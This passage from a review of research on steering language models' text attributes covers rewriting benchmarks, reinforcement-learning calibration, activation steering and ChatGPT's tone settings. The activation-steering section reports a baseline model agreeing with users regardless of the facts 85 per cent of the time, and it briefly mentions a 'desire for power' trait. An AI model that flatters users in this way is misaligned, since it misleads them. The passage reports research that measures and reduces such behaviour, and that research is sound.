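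|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half the change | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Too much change | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Harder and more formal | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

The last rewrite falls 0.1 short of the requested 0.4, so its miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. It also makes an unrequested 0.3 increase in formality. The text moves 0.42 in total, so its orthogonality is 0.3/0.42 = 0.71. Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual movement, so the rewrite is 45 degrees off course. An unchanged copy has no side effects either, so low orthogonality is a good sign only if the text has moved.

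### Side effects in strong models

The main test paired each of 64 texts with 32 targets, giving 2,048 requests. The prompts named the attributes to change, using "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5, and told the model to change nothing else. Because these words are vague, Chang and colleagues rounded the targets and results to the same bands before comparing them. The models included GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, Llama 3 to 3.3, Qwen3 and smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1.

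The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. The sampling rules imply that a typical request requires a move of very roughly 0.65, so returning every text unchanged would probably give an error of about that size. The two models therefore closed only about a third of the distance to the target.

Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly decreased. Even the lowest median orthogonality, from Llama-3.3-70B, was 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees.

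Some of these side effects follow a pattern. When asked for harder text with no mention of formality, Llama-3.3-70B usually made the text more formal too. Its steering error was 0.404 when asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when asked to move them in opposite directions. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models also did worse on the opposing requests. After accounting for the source text and the instructions, many of the correlations between attributes in Llama-3.1-8B's rewrites had the opposite sign to those in the source texts, so the models do not simply copy these links from the texts they rewrite.

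### What better prompts and more training achieved

Prompting helped only with the amount of change. Adding specific editing instructions and removing the instruction to change nothing else reduced Llama-3.1-8B's median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe. Stating the request on a scale from 1 to 10 helped only slightly.

Sampling several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the target worked better. With four rewrites, Llama-3.1-8B had a median error of 0.404, which was lower than GPT-4.1's with one rewrite. But each doubling of the number of rewrites, up to 128, lowered the error by at most 0.031.

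Chang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, giving higher rewards for smaller steering errors. This experiment used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request changed one of them. The table shows averages over 1,024 requests on texts the model had not seen. These averages cannot be compared with the medians above, which come from harder requests.

| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
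|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full error cut that error by 60 per cent, and a single rewrite from the trained model beat the best of 128 from the original. Nearly all the gain came from better calibration. Side effects rose slightly, but this comparison favours the original model because an unchanged text counts as having no side effects. The original model returned 13 per cent of the texts unchanged, and the trained model returned none unchanged. Training on only one part of the error made the other part worse.

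Chang and colleagues also tested the model on requests to change both attributes, which it had not seen in training. Before training, orthogonality was 0.216 when the two changes went in the same direction and 0.330 when they went in opposite directions. After training, it was 0.322 and 0.317. They interpret the disappearance of the gap as a sign that the model controls the attributes more independently. But the gap closed almost entirely because orthogonality got worse on same-direction requests, perhaps because the model no longer avoided errors by changing little.

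### Evaluations from 2026

Asking for a second attribute often weakens control over the first. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked three models for texts at levels 0 to 4 of an attribute such as humour. GPT-4.1 compared the five texts in pairs, and the researchers scored how well the resulting order matched the requested one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. They then added a second attribute with its own level. The results below are for stories.

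| Request | Llama 3.2 11B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour alone | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Humour, plus a level of persuasiveness | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Clarity alone | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Clarity, plus a level of politeness | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.74 |

Labroo and colleagues chose pairs of attributes that people can easily tell apart, so a good method should control them separately. Their measure captures only the order of the texts. A model that made every text one level too funny would still score a perfect 1, so hitting the requested level is harder than these figures suggest.

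Commercial models also miss readability targets by wide margins. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* reports a September 2026 test in which single-prompt texts by gpt-5-mini, grok-4.1-fast and gemini-3-flash were about 1.7 to 3.2 school grades too easy at the two easiest levels, 5.5 to 6.7 too hard at the middle level and 8.6 to 11.6 too hard at the two highest. Length was much closer, within 7 to 12 per cent of the requested word count on average, partly because the program asked for extra words at the easier levels and tried again when a text was too short or too long.

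*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds a similar weakness across steering methods, with control getting worse as requests become more specific. None of these tests includes a flagship model released in 2026, so it is still unclear how closely the newest large models follow requested levels.

### Finding the cause of a miss

A rewrite can miss its target because no version of the text has the requested levels, because such a version exists but the model does not produce it, or because the formula measures the attribute badly. The first problem calls for a new target, the second for a better model, and the third for a better formula.

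Chang and colleagues assume that every target is feasible. Their program requests only levels from 0 to 1, but it does not check whether a given text can have the requested combination of levels. In the running example, the target (8,8) is 5.7 points from B, the closest reply. Even a perfect model would have a steering error of 5.7, which would count against it.

If one of 128 sampled rewrites lands on the target, the model can reach it, even if it seldom does. If none of them lands there, the target may be impossible or merely unlikely. A model that produces a suitable rewrite once in a hundred attempts would still fail to produce one in 128 attempts about 28 per cent of the time. The model trained with reinforcement learning got closer to the target on average than the best of 128 rewrites, so on at least some requests a better rewrite existed than sampling had found. The experiment cannot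 show how much of the remaining error of 0.119 was avoidable.

To check the formulas, Chang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B judge which of two texts was higher on each attribute. It agreed with the formula in 84 per cent of cases for length, 73 per cent for reading difficulty and formality, and 67 per cent for diversity. Word counts are exact, so the disagreement on length must come from the judge or from the wording of the question, since the judge was asked which text was more "verbose". For the other attributes, the formula could also be wrong.

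One rewrite shows how a readability formula can create a side effect. The trained model was asked to make a news story less formal. It changed "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted" and added filler words, which lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words. This raised the formula's estimate of reading difficulty from grade 9.9 to 12.6, although a reader might well find the new version easier.

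This problem is worse in the readability test, because the same formula guides the editing and decides whether it succeeded. The researchers accept that their high success rates are almost no evidence of how hard people find the texts. Their content check looks only for missing names, numbers and keywords, so it would pass an edit that changed a 20 per cent increase to a 20 per cent decrease.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, a toolkit from Apple, separate some of these causes more carefully. They divide an attribute's range into N bands and ask which ones a model lands in at least some minimum share p of the time. To find all such bands with confidence 1 − δ, the number of samples must be at least N and at least

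ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p).

With ten bands, 104 samples are enough to detect, with 95 per cent confidence, every band that the model reaches at least 5 per cent of the time. If no sample falls in a band, a researcher can say with the same confidence that the model reaches it less than 5 per cent of the time. This conclusion applies only to the prompts, starting point and measure used in the test.

The toolkit tests calibration separately, because a model that can write at every level may still miss the one the user requests. Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories at formality levels from 0 to 1, after checking by hand that stories at both extremes were possible. After each attempt, they told the model the requested level and the level it had produced. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models covered the whole range within five attempts. With five examples, Qwen3-4B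 and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Even with feedback, the models often overshot. In a separate test without examples or feedback, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for levels chosen at random.

This method can distinguish an unreachable level from a badly calibrated request, but it does not test the scoring formula or show what inside the model causes a failure.

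### Activation strength is not a level

Activation steering changes a language model's internal state while it writes. The model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called activations. To make a steering vector, researchers average the activations for prompts that show a trait and subtract the average for prompts that do not. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations pushes the output towards the trait. Researchers adjust the size of the push by changing the multiple, called the strength.

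The effect of a given steering strength depends on the model and the layer. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, steered four models towards other languages and shorter replies. They scaled all steering vectors to the same length, but still used strengths of 1 to 8 for the Llama models and 10 to 80 for the Qwen models. Steering worked best at earlier layers for language and mostly at middle layers for conciseness. Language steering at the last layer tested had almost no success at any strength.

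Their conciseness score combines the relevance of the reply with how much shorter it is than the unsteered version. The score has no target length, so it does not measure whether a user who wants 80 words would get 80 words.

Users therefore have to search for a suitable strength. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 1.4 million steered outputs to speed up this search. Its classifier predicts from the first few words of a reply whether steering will work, with a score of about 0.7 out of 1 on concepts outside its training data. Users also have to search for a suitable layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering at the middle layer had almost no useful effect, or made things worse.

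In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) make steering strength work more like a target. Suppose that, along the steering vector, prompts without the trait average 0 and prompts with it average 10. If two new prompts start at 3 and 7, ordinary steering at strength 1 adds 10 to each, so they end at 13 and 17. The new method moves both to 10, regardless of where they start.

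This fixes a level inside the model, but the level of the trait in the text may still vary. In tests on Llama 2 7B, the two methods changed behaviour by similar amounts. Ogasawara and colleagues also found that increasing the steering strength eventually stops working. For one trait, a desire for power, the effect peaked at about half the usual steering strength and then declined.

Steering two traits at once produces side effects like those in the rewriting test. The table shows what happened when the researchers tried to make the model warmer but less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with the user regardless of the facts.

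| Steering | Sycophancy (%) | Warmth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth, vectors added | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| The same, with the vectors separated first | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| The same, with positions set directly | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Separating the vectors recovered some of the lost warmth, but the model was still less warm than without steering, even though the user had asked for more warmth. Ogasawara and colleagues describe two earlier approaches to such conflicts, both from 2025. Nguyen and colleagues train the steering vectors to overlap less and apply them only to selected tokens. Oozeer and colleagues steer with a single non-linear classifier for all the traits.

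### Verbosity and tone settings in products

With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a verbosity setting that developers can set to low, medium or high. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* says the setting helps control whether answers are short and to the point or long and comprehensive. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, it lets developers "hint" that the model should be more or less expansive. OpenAI's help page on response length says the setting influences the level of detail but sets no hard limits, and recommends putting a minimum length in the prompt.

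ChatGPT users have similar controls for tone. In December 2025, OpenAI announced settings for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji, each with the options "more", "less" and "default" (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*). According to OpenAI's help page on these settings, ChatGPT "will try to follow" the chosen style.

These settings resemble activation strengths more than targets, because "more warm" gives a direction without telling the user how warm the result should be. No request can be infeasible, but the user also has no level to check a reply against.

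According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*, OpenAI says that the settings affect only tone and style, not what the chatbot can do. Researchers could check this claim by looking for side effects, including ones that the four formulas in the rewriting test would miss. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation suite for steering methods, would be a suitable starting point because it measures changes in fluency, general abilities and safety. The evaluations by Chang, Labroo and Cheng and their colleagues, and the readability test, all steer models through the wording of the prompt, so their results don't cover these product settings.
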